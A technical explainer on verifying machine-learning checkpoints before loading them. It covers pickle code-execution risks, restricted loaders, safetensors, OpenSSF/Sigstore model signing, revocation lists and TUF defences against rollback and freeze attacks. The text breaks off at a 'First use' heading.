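# Checking signatures, revocation lists and vulnerability advisories before loading machine-learning checkpoints

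## Why the check must come before the file is opened

A machine-learning checkpoint is one or more files that hold a trained model's weights, the numbers that training produced, of which there are sometimes billions. It may also hold other Python objects, such as training settings. Developers save checkpoints so that other programs can use the model without training it again. Many developers work in Python with PyTorch, a deep-learning framework, and NumPy, a library for numerical arrays. To use a checkpoint, a program has to rebuild objects in memory from the file's bytes, which is called deserialization.

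*DITTO* (2026), a paper on a scanner for model files, divides file formats into data-based formats, which hold only values to copy into memory, and code-based formats, which hold instructions. The most familiar code-based format is pickle, Python's own way of storing objects. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *PICKLEBALL* that about 44.9% of the popular repositories on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, contained pickle models. Anyone who can alter a pickle file can choose what the computer does while reading it.

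A load gate is code that decides, before deserialization, whether a program may load a checkpoint. It uses signatures, file fingerprints, lists of withdrawn keys and published records of software flaws. When it runs matters as much as what it checks, because of how pickle works.

### How a pickle file runs

A pickle file is a small program made up of single-step instructions called opcodes. An interpreter inside Python carries them out in order and keeps intermediate values on a stack. Many opcodes only create plain values such as numbers and strings, but others reach outside the file. Kellas and colleagues explain that GLOBAL imports a function or class by name, REDUCE calls a function with arguments from the stack, and BUILD can change an object's attributes. When the program halts, the object on top of the stack becomes the result of the load.

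These lines are harmless and show the effect:

```python
import pickle

class Greeting:
    def __reduce__(self):
        return (print, ("this line ran during loading",))

data = pickle.dumps(Greeting())
result = pickle.loads(data)   # prints: this line ran during loading
```

The `__reduce__` method specifies how to rebuild an object by returning a function and its arguments. `pickle.dumps` writes out the function's name and the arguments, and `pickle.loads` looks up the function and calls it. Here the function is `print`, so a message appears on the screen and `result` is `None`, the return value of `print`, instead of a `Greeting` object. The program has no chance to look at `data` before the call happens.

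If the file calls `os.system`, which passes a string to the command line, instead of `print`, it runs a shell command. The documentation for Python's *pickle* module includes a hand-written 35-byte stream that does this with the command `echo hello world`. The stream names the module `os` and the function `system`, supplies the command as a string, packs it into a tuple of arguments, calls the function and stops. The caller gets back 0, the command's exit status. The file doesn't have to contain any malicious code, because pickle stores functions by name and `os.system` comes with Python.

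A loader cannot simply forbid function calls, because legitimate files depend on them. PyTorch's pickles, for example, call a function to rebuild each tensor (the multi-dimensional arrays that hold a model's weights). A loader can, however, restrict which functions a file may call. Python lets programmers override the `find_class` method, which the unpickler invokes whenever a pickle refers to a function or class. The example in Python's manual permits five built-in types and blocks `os.system` and `eval`. To inspect a pickle without loading it, the `pickletools` module can list its opcodes without executing them.

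A program that loads an unrestricted pickle before verifying it checks too late, and the result of the check cannot be trusted. Any hostile code in the file has already run in the same process as the check, with the same permissions. It could have replaced the checking function, or put a clean copy of the file back on disk in time for the check to pass. Verifying the file first still requires reading it, but computing a fingerprint treats the contents as plain bytes, without interpreting them.

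### What each loader will run

PyTorch's usual loading function, `torch.load`, reads files that normally end in `.pt` or `.pth`. Since version 1.6.0, these files have by default been uncompressed ZIP archives, with a layout described in PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*. The `data.pkl` entry contains the pickle program, the `data/` folder contains the raw numbers in one file for each block of storage, and two small entries record the byte order and a version number. Most of a checkpoint is therefore usually inert, and the dangerous part is `data.pkl`, which may be tiny compared with the weights. *DITTO* divides loading into three stages: the framework locates the pickle stream inside the container, the interpreter runs it, and the resulting objects form the model.

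With `weights_only=False`, the second stage uses Python's ordinary unpickler, which will call anything the file specifies. With `weights_only=True`, PyTorch uses a restricted unpickler that cannot import anything dynamically and accepts only the functions and classes needed for ordinary tensors, some primitive types, and whatever the user has added to an allowlist. PyTorch's developers made this mode the default in version 2.6, after warning of the change since version 2.4. *BC-Breaking Change*, the PyTorch forum post that announced it, describes the old default as inherently unsafe.

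The new default applies only if the caller passes no `pickle_module` argument. Setting the environment variable `TORCH_FORCE_NO_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD=1` turns the restriction off for every call that does not set `weights_only` itself. Some libraries also turn it off. Kellas and colleagues describe flair, a language-processing library whose loading function sets `weights_only=False` because its models need functions outside the allowlist. A gate should therefore pass `weights_only=True` explicitly, which `TORCH_FORCE_NO_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD` cannot override. For third-party code that the operator cannot edit, setting `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD=1` imposes the restricted mode on all calls.

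When the restricted unpickler meets a function that is not on its allowlist, it stops with an error. The message says to turn off the restriction or add the function to the allowlist, in either case only if the user trusts the source. That is a poor moment to decide, with a server waiting to start. An operator can decide earlier by running `get_unsafe_globals_in_checkpoint`, which lists the functions and classes in a file that are not on the allowlist, without executing the file. The list can be incomplete because some types, including NumPy's data types, are created only during unpickling.

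PyTorch's *SECURITY.md*, in its version 2.6 wording, describes the restricted mode as secure to the developers' knowledge, but with a much larger attack surface than safetensors, a format that stores no code. The current notes are more guarded, warning that the mode does not prevent denial of service, that memory corruption might still occur, and that a load can succeed yet return an object that makes later code read or write out of bounds. PyTorch's *torch.load* reference page still warns never to load data from an untrusted source, even though the restricted mode is now on by default. Researchers have also found flaws in the restricted unpickler itself, including the memory corruption recorded in OSV's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026). A check that runs before the file is opened keeps unapproved bytes away from the unpickler, so an attacker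 without the publisher's approval cannot reach such a flaw through the checkpoint.

*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that a program that loads with `weights_only=True` must first build the model to put the weights into. The code that builds the model comes from outside the checkpoint, typically from an installed library, and the check on the weights does not cover that code.

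NumPy has a similar switch, the `allow_pickle` argument of `numpy.load`. This function reads `.npy` files, which hold one array each, and `.npz` files, which are archives of several arrays. Arrays of numbers or fixed-width text don't need pickle, but object arrays, whose elements are arbitrary Python objects, do. `allow_pickle` controls whether the function may unpickle object arrays. NumPy's developers changed its default to `False` in version 1.16.3 in response to a vulnerability report. With that setting, NumPy raises a `ValueError` if a file holds an object array. Passing `allow_pickle=True` also removes the limit on the size of the file's header, because NumPy then treats the file as trusted.

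A publisher can create this choice by accident when saving a list of class names. Names saved as fixed-width strings load with the default settings, but the same names saved as an object array do not. The quickest fix is to set `allow_pickle=True`, but this also permits loading any pickle that someone later puts in the file's place. It is better to save the array again as plain text.

Safetensors, which Hugging Face developed, removes the instructions instead of restricting them. According to Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*, the file starts with eight bytes giving the length of a header. The header is JSON, a plain-text data format, and lists each tensor's name, number type, shape, and start and end positions in the block of raw numbers that fills the rest of the file. A tensor of shape 1 × 16 × 256 in 16-bit numbers has 4,096 two-byte values, so its start and end positions must be 8,192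 bytes apart. The header may also contain a set of text labels, but nothing else.

The remaining rules block other attacks. No two tensors may overlap, and their positions must account for every byte of the number block, which prevents anyone from building a file that is also valid in a second format. The library limits the header to 100 MB so that a huge one cannot overwhelm the parser. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that the security firm Trail of Bits audited the library, and safetensors is now the default format for distributing models on Hugging Face. The project moved to the PyTorch Foundation in April 2026, and Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) mentions work towards using it inside PyTorch's core. A 2026 release of PyTorch already lets `torch.load` read `.safetensors` files directly, although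 the developers mark that interface as unstable.

Safetensors addresses only the risk of code execution. The library does not check the numbers in the weights, which may even include infinities and "not a number" values. Someone can swap one set of weights for another and produce a valid file, so a publisher using safetensors still needs a way to show that the weights are the ones it released.

### Release 7 and its gate

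The example used from here on is a server about to load release 7 of a model, which has three files. `encoder.pt` holds the weights, `labels.npy` holds the class names, and `config.json` holds the settings from which the program builds the model. Parsing JSON does not by itself let a file run code, but the settings determine what the program does next, so `config.json` needs as much protection as the other files.

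The gate recognises files by their digests. A digest is a short fingerprint of a file's bytes, here computed with SHA-256, a standard function whose output is always 256 bits long. Changing one byte of `encoder.pt` changes its digest, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same digest. The CRC32 checksums that PyTorch writes into its archives catch accidental damage, but an attacker who edits the file can recompute them.

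A digest helps only if it comes from someone reliable, and a signature shows who it came from. The publisher signs a message with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed it and that it has not changed since. Python's manual suggests a simpler method, HMAC, for detecting tampering with pickles. HMAC uses one shared secret both to make and to check an authentication code, so any server that can verify a file could also forge one. That is acceptable inside a single program but unsuitable for a publisher with many customers.

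Release 7 comes with a signed manifest, in which the publisher lists the release number and the release's files with their digests. A publisher may add an attestation, a signed statement tied to an artifact's digest that gives facts such as who built the artifact and from what. None of this guarantees how the model will behave. *Modelstamp* (2026) describes a tool for verifying model files before deserialization. It notes that a malicious file may pass verification if it was already there when someone recorded the reference values, while a harmless file may fail if someone edited it afterwards.

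The server keeps three more things on hand:

- a revocation list, which names keys, certificates (signed records that tie a key to an identity) or artifacts that were once trusted and no longer are;
- an advisory snapshot, a dated local copy of a database of advisories, each of which is a published record that certain versions of a software package have a vulnerability;
- a stored record of the last release the server accepted, which at this point reads 6.

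Advisories cover the software that reads the checkpoint, here PyTorch and NumPy, not the checkpoint itself. The snapshot's date matters because advisories change after publication. OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source software, published its record of the memory-corruption flaw on 27 January 2026 and modified it on 3 February, so a copy made between those dates holds an older version.

The stored record guards against rollback, in which an attacker presents an older release, list or snapshot that was once valid as if it were current. The publisher's signature on release 5 still verifies, so without the record the server could not detect that release 5 is out of date. In a related attack, called a freeze, the attacker withholds updates so that the verifier keeps accepting old data. If release 8 exists but the attacker blocks all information about it, release 7 still passes the comparison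 with the record.

The gate runs its checks in this order:

1. File ownership: confirm that no untrusted account can write to the files or the folders that contain them.
2. Signature: verify the manifest with a public key that the server already holds.
3. Digests: recompute the SHA-256 digest of all three files and compare each with the manifest.
4. Revocation: confirm that the revocation list names neither the signing key nor anything in the release.
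5. Release number: confirm that 7 is not lower than the number in the stored record.
6. Advisories: look up the installed PyTorch and NumPy versions in the advisory snapshot.
7. Load: call `torch.load` with `weights_only=True` and `numpy.load` with `allow_pickle=False`, and parse `config.json`.

The signature has to be checked before any step that relies on the manifest, because until then the manifest's digests and release number could be the attacker's own. Loading has to come last. Checks 4 to 6 could run before the digests, which would avoid reading a large file that the gate is going to refuse anyway. The gate should also fail closed, which means refusing the load when a check fails or cannot be completed. It should refuse when the revocation list is missing or a snapshot is unreadable, because otherwise an attacker could defeat a check by deleting the data it needs.

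File ownership comes first because every later result is about bytes on a disk, and those bytes can change. During the check-to-load gap, the time between verifying a file and reading it for use, anyone with write access could replace the `encoder.pt` that the gate has just approved. Memory mapping, which both `torch.load` and `numpy.load` offer, can lengthen this gap because it leaves the numbers on disk until the program uses them. A server that loads `encoder.pt` this way may still be reading parts of it for the first time hours after the gate has finished.

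## What the signing specifications guarantee

Checks 2 and 3 of the gate rely on the signed manifest that came with release 7. Publishers can use an existing specification for this manifest, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), which covers signing a whole model at once. It comes with an open-source library, `model_signing`, that both signs and verifies. Engineers from Google, NVIDIA and the security firm HiddenLayer led the work within the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. The library reached version 1.0 in April 2025, as Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) announced in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*.

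Specifications and their documentation show what a check can prove if the software follows the design, the cryptography holds and the right people control the keys. They don't show how often those conditions are met in practice.

### From three files to one signature

To sign a release, the publisher's software first hashes every file in the release folder, which gives three digests for release 7. The default algorithm is SHA-256, according to Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing* reference page. Sigstore is an open-source project for signing software, and its contributors maintain the `model_signing` library. Because hashing is the slowest part of the process, the library can also cut large files into 1 GB pieces and hash them in parallel. The manifest then lists pieces instead of whole files, and the verifier must cut the files the same way.

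The manifest pairs each file's path with its digest. Using one manifest for the whole release prevents a mix-up that separate signatures would allow. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that when a publisher signs each file individually, users can combine signed files that do not belong together. For example, someone could pair `encoder.pt` from release 7 with `labels.npy` from release 6. Both signatures would verify, but if the publisher had reordered the classes between releases, the program would mislabel its predictions.

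The library writes the manifest as an in-toto statement. In-toto is a framework for signed statements about software. Each statement has a subject, which identifies an artifact by its digest, and a predicate, which holds what the signer asserts about it. For release 7, simplified and with shortened digests, the statement looks like this:

```json
{
  "subject": [{"name": "release-7", "digest": {"sha256": "c41f..."}}],
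  "predicate": {
    "resources": [
      {"name": "config.json", "digest": "07ab..."},
      {"name": "encoder.pt",  "digest": "9e52..."},
      {"name": "labels.npy",  "digest": "d3f8..."}
    ]
  }
}
```

The digest in the subject is a root digest, which the library computes from the three file digests, so one value identifies the whole release. The README in Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) instead describes the file list as part of the subject, so anyone writing their own verifier should check the layout against an actual signature file.

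The software then signs the statement and stores the statement and signature in a DSSE (Dead Simple Signing Envelope). The signature also covers a label giving the type of the contents, so an attacker cannot pass off the signed bytes as another kind of document. The library puts the envelope in a Sigstore bundle, which adds the material a verifier needs to check the signature, such as a chain of certificates. OMS uses this bundle format even when the publisher signs with its own key and never contacts Sigstore's services.

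The bundle is a separate file, called `model.sig` by default, so signing does not change the checkpoint. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group that develops security guidance, explains in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) that putting signatures inside models would mean adapting every model format, and the number of formats keeps growing.

The manifest has no standard place for the release number yet. In *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (2025), Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues describe an optional section for custom fields as future work, and list the model version among the metadata they hope to add. Until that section exists, the publisher of release 7 can write the number into `config.json`. The signature covers that file, so the gate can safely use the number once the digests match.

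The verifier first checks the signature on the bundle's envelope and extracts the signed manifest. It then hashes the files on disk, builds a second manifest from the hashes and compares the two. OpenSSF recommends checking signatures each time someone uses a model. CoSAI advises checking them as close to use as possible, ideally just before the program reads the model from disk into memory, which is when the load gate does so.

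### Tampering with release 7

If an attacker changes only one byte of `encoder.pt`, the signature still verifies because it covers the manifest, which has not changed. The file's new digest no longer matches the one in the manifest, so check 3 rejects the release. In a similar case in Red Hat's walk-through, someone deletes `config.json` from a signed language model and verification fails with the error "Signature mismatch". The wording is misleading, since the files have changed but the signature is still valid. Version 1.1.0 of the library gives more detail about the cause.

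Now suppose the attacker leaves the three files alone and adds a fourth, `helpers.py`, in case some program imports whatever Python code it finds in the folder. The signature verifies and all three listed digests match, so a gate that only checks each manifest entry, as check 3 literally describes, would accept the release. The gate also has to refuse the release if any file on disk is missing from the manifest.

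The OMS reference library does this by default. It hashes everything in the folder, so the second manifest has four entries, the signed manifest has three, and the comparison fails. Sigstore's *Releases*, the project's change log, lists `--ignore_unsigned_files`, an option added in version 1.1.0 that makes the command-line tool accept extra files. A gate should leave this option off.

Even with the option off, the library's default check skips four names used by Git and GitHub: `.git/`, `.gitattributes`, `.github/` and `.gitignore`. An attacker can therefore place a file under `.github/` without causing a mismatch. Publishers may also exclude other files, such as `README.md`. Since version 1.1.0 the signature has recorded these exclusions, and the verifier can skip the same files automatically. The simplest protection is for the program to open only files that the manifest lists.

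Symbolic links, entries that point to a file stored elsewhere, cause an error by default. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, which gives instructions for checking NVIDIA's own models, uses the `--allow_symlinks` option. A gate that also uses this option has to check who can write to the linked files as well as to the release folder.

The manifest protects only the files that the publisher includes in it. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through wrapper templates and metadata, which publishers often leave unsigned when they sign weights or packaged programs. Signing the whole release and verifying it at the time of use prevents that attack by design. If the publisher of release 7 had signed only `encoder.pt`, an attacker could change the settings in `config.json` and every check would still pass.

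The most thorough attacker replaces all the files and writes a new manifest with correct digests, so the release passes check 3. If the attacker keeps the old signature, check 2 rejects the release because that signature covers the old manifest. If the attacker signs the new manifest with their own key, the signature is mathematically valid, and check 2 rejects the release only if the gate compares the signer with the one it expects.

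Bugs in the code can defeat a correct design. According to the change log, the command-line tool had a bug that made it report that verification had passed and return a success code even when verification had failed. Version 1.0.1 fixed it. A deployment script that relied on the success code would have loaded a tampered model. Operators can catch faults like this by giving the gate a deliberately damaged release and checking that the gate rejects it.

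### Naming the expected signer

Anyone can create a key pair and sign a file with it in seconds, and anyone with an account at a supported login provider can obtain a valid Sigstore signature. A check that tests only whether a signature is valid will therefore accept an attacker's signed release as well as the publisher's.

The library does not let callers skip the question of who signed. Signing and hashing both work with default settings, but verification does not. Sigstore's *model_signing*, the main documentation page, explains that the caller must configure the method because no sensible default exists. If the publisher of release 7 signs through Sigstore, the gate's call looks like this:

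```python
from model_signing import verifying

verifying.Config().use_sigstore_verifier(
    identity=EXPECTED_IDENTITY,
    oidc_issuer=EXPECTED_ISSUER,
).verify("release-7", "release-7.sig")
```

The first value is the signer's identity, such as an email address, and the second is the login provider that confirmed it. The gate needs both, because the same address confirmed by another provider does not establish the same identity. For example, IBM's *Signature verification*, the instructions for IBM's Granite models, uses the address `Granite.Preview@ibm.com` and IBM's own login service. The library raises an error if verification fails, so the surrounding code must not catch that error and continue.

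An automated build system can also sign. On GitHub Actions, a service that runs build scripts, the signing identity is the script's location and the branch it ran from. A gate set to accept only the release script on the `main` branch will reject a signature made by another script in the same organisation. This is narrower than trusting an employee's account, which the employee may also use for other things.

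The expected identity must come from the server's own configuration. If the gate reads it from a file that arrives with the release, an attacker who replaces the release can also replace the expected signer. Keys carry the same risk. Red Hat explains that when publishers sign without Sigstore's login service, the bundle's verification material is the public key or certificate chain itself. Verifying a bundle with the key inside it shows only that whoever made the bundle had the matching private key.

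CoSAI treats the expected identity as one part of a deployment policy, the rules an operator writes in advance. The verifier first checks the signer's identity against the policy, then checks the model's integrity. The policy can also include rules about things that no signature covers, such as CoSAI's example of a ban on pickle files. An operator with that rule would refuse `encoder.pt` even if its signature were valid, and ask the publisher for a safetensors version.

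### What each signing option asks the verifier to trust

OMS lets the publisher choose the signing method. The manifest is the same for every method, but the people and systems the verifier relies on vary with the method.

| Signing option | What the server holds beforehand | What the verifier must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Key pair | The publisher's public key | That the key really came from the publisher, and that nobody has stolen the private key |
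| Self-signed certificate | That certificate | The same as for a key pair, since nobody else has checked the name on the certificate |
| Certificate from an authority | The authority's root certificate | That the authority checks whom it certifies, and that nobody has stolen the signing key |
| Sigstore | The expected identity and login provider, and Sigstore's own root keys | The login provider, the security of the publisher's account, Sigstore's certificate authority and its public log |

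Signing with a key pair involves the fewest parts, but getting the right public key onto the server is difficult. Simon Josefsson (2026), writing on the oss-security mailing list, notes that the older signing system PGP has long struggled with key distribution, and suggests that newer signing tools have given up on the problem. A publisher can compare the key's fingerprint over the phone with one large customer, but not with thousands of anonymous users.

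A certificate authority is a third party that confirms who owns a key and signs a certificate to that effect, so the server needs only the authority's root certificate. The verification command in Maruseac and colleagues' instructions for this option specifies the trusted root but has no setting for the signer's name. If the root belongs to a public authority with many customers, some of the other customers' certificates may also pass. An operator can avoid this by trusting a root that the publisher uses only for its releases, or by adding a check on the signer's certificate.

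NVIDIA's instructions have the user download a certificate from NVIDIA's model catalogue and verify the model's signature against it. This works well if the operator fetches the certificate once, confirms it through a separate channel and keeps it. If the gate downloaded it again before every load, an attacker who took over the catalogue could replace the model, the signature and the certificate together.

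Sigstore lets publishers sign without a long-lived key. The publisher's software creates a temporary key pair, and the publisher logs in through a provider such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft. The provider issues a token, which the software sends to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, with proof that it holds the temporary private key. Fulcio returns a certificate that links the temporary public key to the login identity and is typically valid for only ten minutes. The software signs the manifest and sends a record of the signature to Rekor, a public log whose entries cannot be changed or deleted. Rekor returns a proof that the entry is in the log. The software adds this proof to the bundle and can then discard the private key.

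The certificate will usually have expired by the time a server loads release 7, but the verifier can use the timestamp in the log entry to confirm that the signing happened while the certificate was valid. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the post that introduced version 1.0, notes that anyone can verify the signature this way at any later time. The certificate's short lifetime also reduces the need to revoke certificates, though an operator still needs another way to stop trusting a publisher or a particular release.

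Someone who steals a long-lived key can sign as many releases as they like, and the publisher may never find out. Someone who takes over a publisher's login account can also sign, but a Sigstore verifier accepts only signatures that have an entry in the public log. The same post describes this logging as protection against a rogue insider who releases models in the company's name. The log helps only if someone monitors it, and the library's README recommends that signers watch it for their own identity. The gate confirms that an entry exists, but not that the publisher meant to create it.

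Sigstore requires the verifier to rely on a central service. Josefsson accepts that Sigstore needs a central log but does not see this as a major problem, because the design includes outside monitors and witnesses. Large companies report more practical difficulties. In *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025), an interview study of practitioners who use Sigstore, one participant doubted that the public service could handle the number of signatures the company needed. Others described incomplete documentation and wanted to sign and verify offline.

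Companies can instead run a private copy of the service. The verifier then needs that copy's root keys, which the operator downloads and registers once. Securesign's *Model Transparency* explains this step for a modified version of the library. The root keys should be obtained as carefully as a publisher's public key, because every later check depends on them.

### The case for signing in model hubs

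In *Position: Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (ICML 2025), Meiklejohn and colleagues make the fullest argument for using Sigstore with models. They argue that the open-model ecosystem has serious supply-chain risks and that attackers have already exploited some of them, for example by replacing a model with malware. A user who downloads a model from a public site has no proof that it is the one the publisher meant to release.

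Meiklejohn and colleagues borrow from Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates that followed the 2011 hack of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. The logs do not stop an authority from issuing a false certificate, but they let the website's owner discover it. Meiklejohn and colleagues want model publishers to record signatures in Rekor in the same way. Users could then confirm that they have the same version of a model as everyone else, not one altered specially for them, and publishers could spot signatures they did not make.

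One proposal is to build signing into hubs, the sites where people share models. Publishers already log in to upload, so the hub could act as the login provider and make signing part of every upload by default. The hub would check the signature and display the result, and users could also check it themselves.

That convenience weakens the protection against the hub itself. If the hub confirms publishers' identities, an attacker who controls it could obtain a certificate in a publisher's name and sign a replacement for release 7. The replacement would pass the gate because it would have the expected identity, the expected login provider and a genuine log entry. Only a publisher watching the log would notice. CoSAI's paper claims that signing completely eliminates the risk of a compromised distributor altering a model, but this is true only if verifiers check the signature and the distributor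 does not decide who counts as the publisher. An operator worried about the hub should prefer signatures that rely on a separate provider or on the publisher's own key.

Meiklejohn and colleagues acknowledge that their approach detects misuse instead of preventing it, and that many attacks use deception that no signature can stop, such as uploading a model under a name that resembles a famous one. An attacker who does this can sign the model under their own identity, and a user who has not named the expected signer will see a valid signature. When the model is large, hashing takes up nearly all of the signing time. In their tests, contacting the log added about half a second, while verifying the signature took about six milliseconds and needed no connection.

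They also answer the objection that such measures are premature, because the tools are still changing, and too expensive to be practical. They reply that signing is cheap and that hubs can adopt it without changes to frameworks such as PyTorch. This addresses the expense for publishers better than the burden on users, who must still set up their servers to check signatures. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that checking on the serving side is still manual. The closest existing tool it found works with Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many servers, and adds a verification step that must finish before the model server starts.

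### A signature identifies who made a claim

Even when every check succeeds and the signer is the right one, the signed statement may be untrue. CoSAI recommends viewing signatures through what it calls the claimant model, in which the producer of a model makes claims about it and a signature ties each claim to an identity. The consumer decides which identities to believe and about what. If a claim proves false, the consumer can trust that identity less, and the signature makes it hard for the signer to deny having made the claim.

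CoSAI divides these claims into three kinds:

- An integrity claim states that a model has a particular digest.
- A provenance claim states that a particular process produced the model from particular inputs.
- A property claim states some other fact about the model, such as its score on a benchmark.

The OMS signature for release 7 is a claim about the files' integrity, which the gate can test directly by hashing them. If the publisher signs a benchmark score of 94%, the gate can confirm that the publisher claimed that score for these exact files, but it cannot confirm the score without running the benchmark. The publisher might have lied or made a mistake in the evaluation. CoSAI's paper says that consumers can believe an attestation once its signature is valid, but this is too strong unless they already have reason to trust the signer's honesty and competence.

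CoSAI advises signing a model as soon as possible after training, because an insider could alter it before publication. If the publisher signs only at publication, the signature will cover any altered files, and they will pass every later signature check.

Provenance claims need a separate attestation. The best-known format comes from SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a set of security levels for building software. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) lists what a SLSA provenance attestation records: who ran the build, the instructions and parameters, the environment variables and the digests of the components used. The attestation uses the same in-toto and DSSE layers as OMS, so the two look alike from the outside, but an OMS signature on `encoder.pt` gives no information about how the publisher trained the model. Neither format shows how the file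 reached the server. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) notes that an artifact signed once and uploaded to two sites carries the same signature on both.

In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, OMS contributor ralphbean argues for keeping the integrity signature separate from provenance and other attestations. People keep adding attestations after release, such as security scan results. If the model signature covered a file that collects them, each addition would change the file's digest and break the signature. The attestations can instead refer to the model by its root digest, so an attestation written for one release will not match the next.

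An attacker can delete an attestation without affecting the model signature. The proposed remedy is a policy on the consumer's side. If the server operator cares about provenance, the gate must require a provenance attestation from a named signer and refuse to load the model without one. The operator should also store later attestations outside the release folder, because the library rejects unlisted files by default.

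Provenance is harder to check for training data than for software. An Internet-Draft by Sharif, an individual proposal and not an adopted standard, defines separate signatures over the digest of the model's weights and over a single root digest computed from the digests of every document in the training data. The gate can check the first signature completely because it has the weights. Without the training documents, it can confirm only that the publisher signed the root digest.

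Meiklejohn and colleagues propose a similar commitment to training data that would let a publisher later prove whether a given document was in the set without revealing the rest. They acknowledge that this does not prove the publisher trained the model on that set. A publisher could commit to one set and train on another. Existing methods for proving how a model was trained either give the verifier the training data or, where they keep it private, require too much computation to use on large models.

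## What update-security specifications say about revocation and rollback

Suppose the publisher withdrew release 5 of the model after finding that someone had tampered with its training data. The withdrawal does not change the files, the manifest or the publisher's public key, so the signature on release 5 is still mathematically valid, and checks 2 and 3 of the gate both pass. The server can detect the withdrawal only from information outside the release.

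Software updaters had this problem long before model loaders did. In *A Look In the Mirror*, Cappos, Samuel and colleagues studied ten popular package managers, the programs that download and install software. All ten had security mechanisms, but also flaws that a malicious mirror (a server offering copies of the files) could exploit. Research like this led to The Update Framework (TUF), a specification for securing software updates that its developers began in late 2009. TUF does not inspect the contents of the files it distributes, so it suits checkpoints as well as software.

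*PEP 458* (Kuppusamy, Diaz and colleagues, 2013), the accepted proposal for adding TUF to the Python Package Index (PyPI), describes an updater that checks every file's signature against a key it trusts. Besides the rollback and freeze attacks already described, such an updater is vulnerable to a subtler attack, in which the attacker sends a file that is newer than the updater's copy but not the newest.

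### Four attacks on a server that checks signatures

The Update Framework's *Security* page covers rollback and freeze attacks, as well as the related fast-forward and mix-and-match attacks. The examples involve the server from the running example, which has already accepted release 6, and a neglected server that loaded release 5 before that release was withdrawn and has not updated since.

- In a rollback attack, the attacker offers release 5 to the first server as the current release.
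- In a freeze attack, the neglected server receives the same old listing every day, with release 5 at the top, and never learns of the withdrawal or of releases 6 and 7.
- In a fast-forward attack, the attacker raises version numbers far beyond their current value, so that the client mistakes later genuine updates for rollbacks. If the neglected server accepts a listing numbered 1,000,000, it will refuse the publisher's genuine listing number 13, which withdraws release 5.
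- In a mix-and-match attack, the attacker combines files that never existed together. The server receives today's list of releases with a revocation list from before the withdrawal, which does not mention release 5.

Rollback, freeze and mix-and-match attacks need no key, only a way to answer requests meant for the server. A fast-forward attack needs a signing key, because the attacker has to sign a version number that the publisher never issued. *Mercury* (Kuppusamy, Diaz and Cappos, 2017) considers it much less severe than a rollback, since it only blocks installation, which an attacker who controls the repository could also do by sending nothing. It becomes serious if the client has no safe way to recover.

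### How TUF divides the signing

TUF splits the publisher's authority among four roles. Each role has its own keys and signs its own metadata file, which carries a version number and an expiry date. A role can require several signatures, so that one stolen key is not enough to sign for that role. The lifetimes in the table come from *PEP 458* and *Tool release metadata v1*, a current specification in which the open-source project Morphir applies TUF to its own tools.

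| Role | What its file contains | Lifetime at PyPI | Maximum lifetime at Morphir |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The keys that clients should trust for every role, including root | 1 year | 366 days |
| Targets | The path, size and digest of each file on offer | 1 year | 30 days |
| Snapshot | The current version number of each targets file | 1 day | 7 days |
| Timestamp | The version number and digest of the current snapshot file | 1 day | 24 hours |

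The figure for PyPI's targets role applies only to the top-level file, which delegates the listing of individual packages to other roles. Those listings expire after one day.

The client first reads the small timestamp file, which identifies the current snapshot file. The snapshot file gives the version of the targets file, and the targets file gives the digests of the distributed files. If an attacker substitutes an old targets file, its version won't match the one in the snapshot file. A publisher that already makes OMS manifests can list each release's signature bundle in the targets file and keep the digests of individual files in the manifest.

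The division also gives the most exposed key the least power. A computer has to sign the timestamp file automatically every day, so its key stays online, where an intruder may reach it. A thief with only that key can carry out a freeze, but cannot get a new file accepted. The root and targets keys can stay offline, on hardware with no connection to the publisher's servers. PyPI cannot keep every listing key offline, because developers expect their uploads to appear at once. A publisher that releases a model a few times a year has no similar reason to keep a listing key online.

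A snapshot file lists version numbers and can also list digests. Without digests, a malicious mirror that has stolen a project's key can substitute a false file with the same version number. *Mercury* reports that including digests for PyPI, which had about 59,000 projects at the time, increased a new user's first metadata download from 319 KB to 2.4 MB. For a publisher with a few models, the extra data is trivial compared with the checkpoint, so its snapshot should include digests.

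### The acceptance rule

A server should accept a metadata file only if the signature is valid, the version is not below the stored version, and the current time is before the expiry date. In Python, with the details of each step left out:

```python
def accept(new, stored, now):
    verify_signatures(new)     # raises an error if invalid
    if stored is not None and new.version < stored.version:
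        raise RollbackError
    if now >= new.expires:
        raise ExpiredError
    save(new)                  # only after every check has passed
```

The signature check stops forged and altered files, and the version check stops rollbacks. The expiry check only limits how long a freeze can last. If timestamp files expire after 24 hours, an attacker can hide the withdrawal of release 5 for up to a day after the last genuine timestamp. Mix-and-match attacks fail because the files along the chain must also agree with one another.

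None of the three conditions stops a fast-forward attack, since a very high version number passes them all. TUF instead provides a way to recover. Once the publisher has regained control, it replaces the stolen keys in a new root file. A client that finds new timestamp or snapshot keys there deletes its stored timestamp and snapshot files, so it can accept lower version numbers again. This reset depends on the root keys, and nobody has to delete records by hand on each server.

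TUF's version numbers apply to the metadata files, not to the models. If the current targets file lists both release 5 and release 7, TUF accepts both. PyPI works this way deliberately so that users can still install older packages. The gate therefore has to compare release numbers itself (check 5), in addition to TUF's check of metadata versions, and the publisher has to remove release 5 from the targets file when withdrawing it. The gate must also accept a release number equal to the stored one, or the server could not reload release 7 after a restart.

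#### First use

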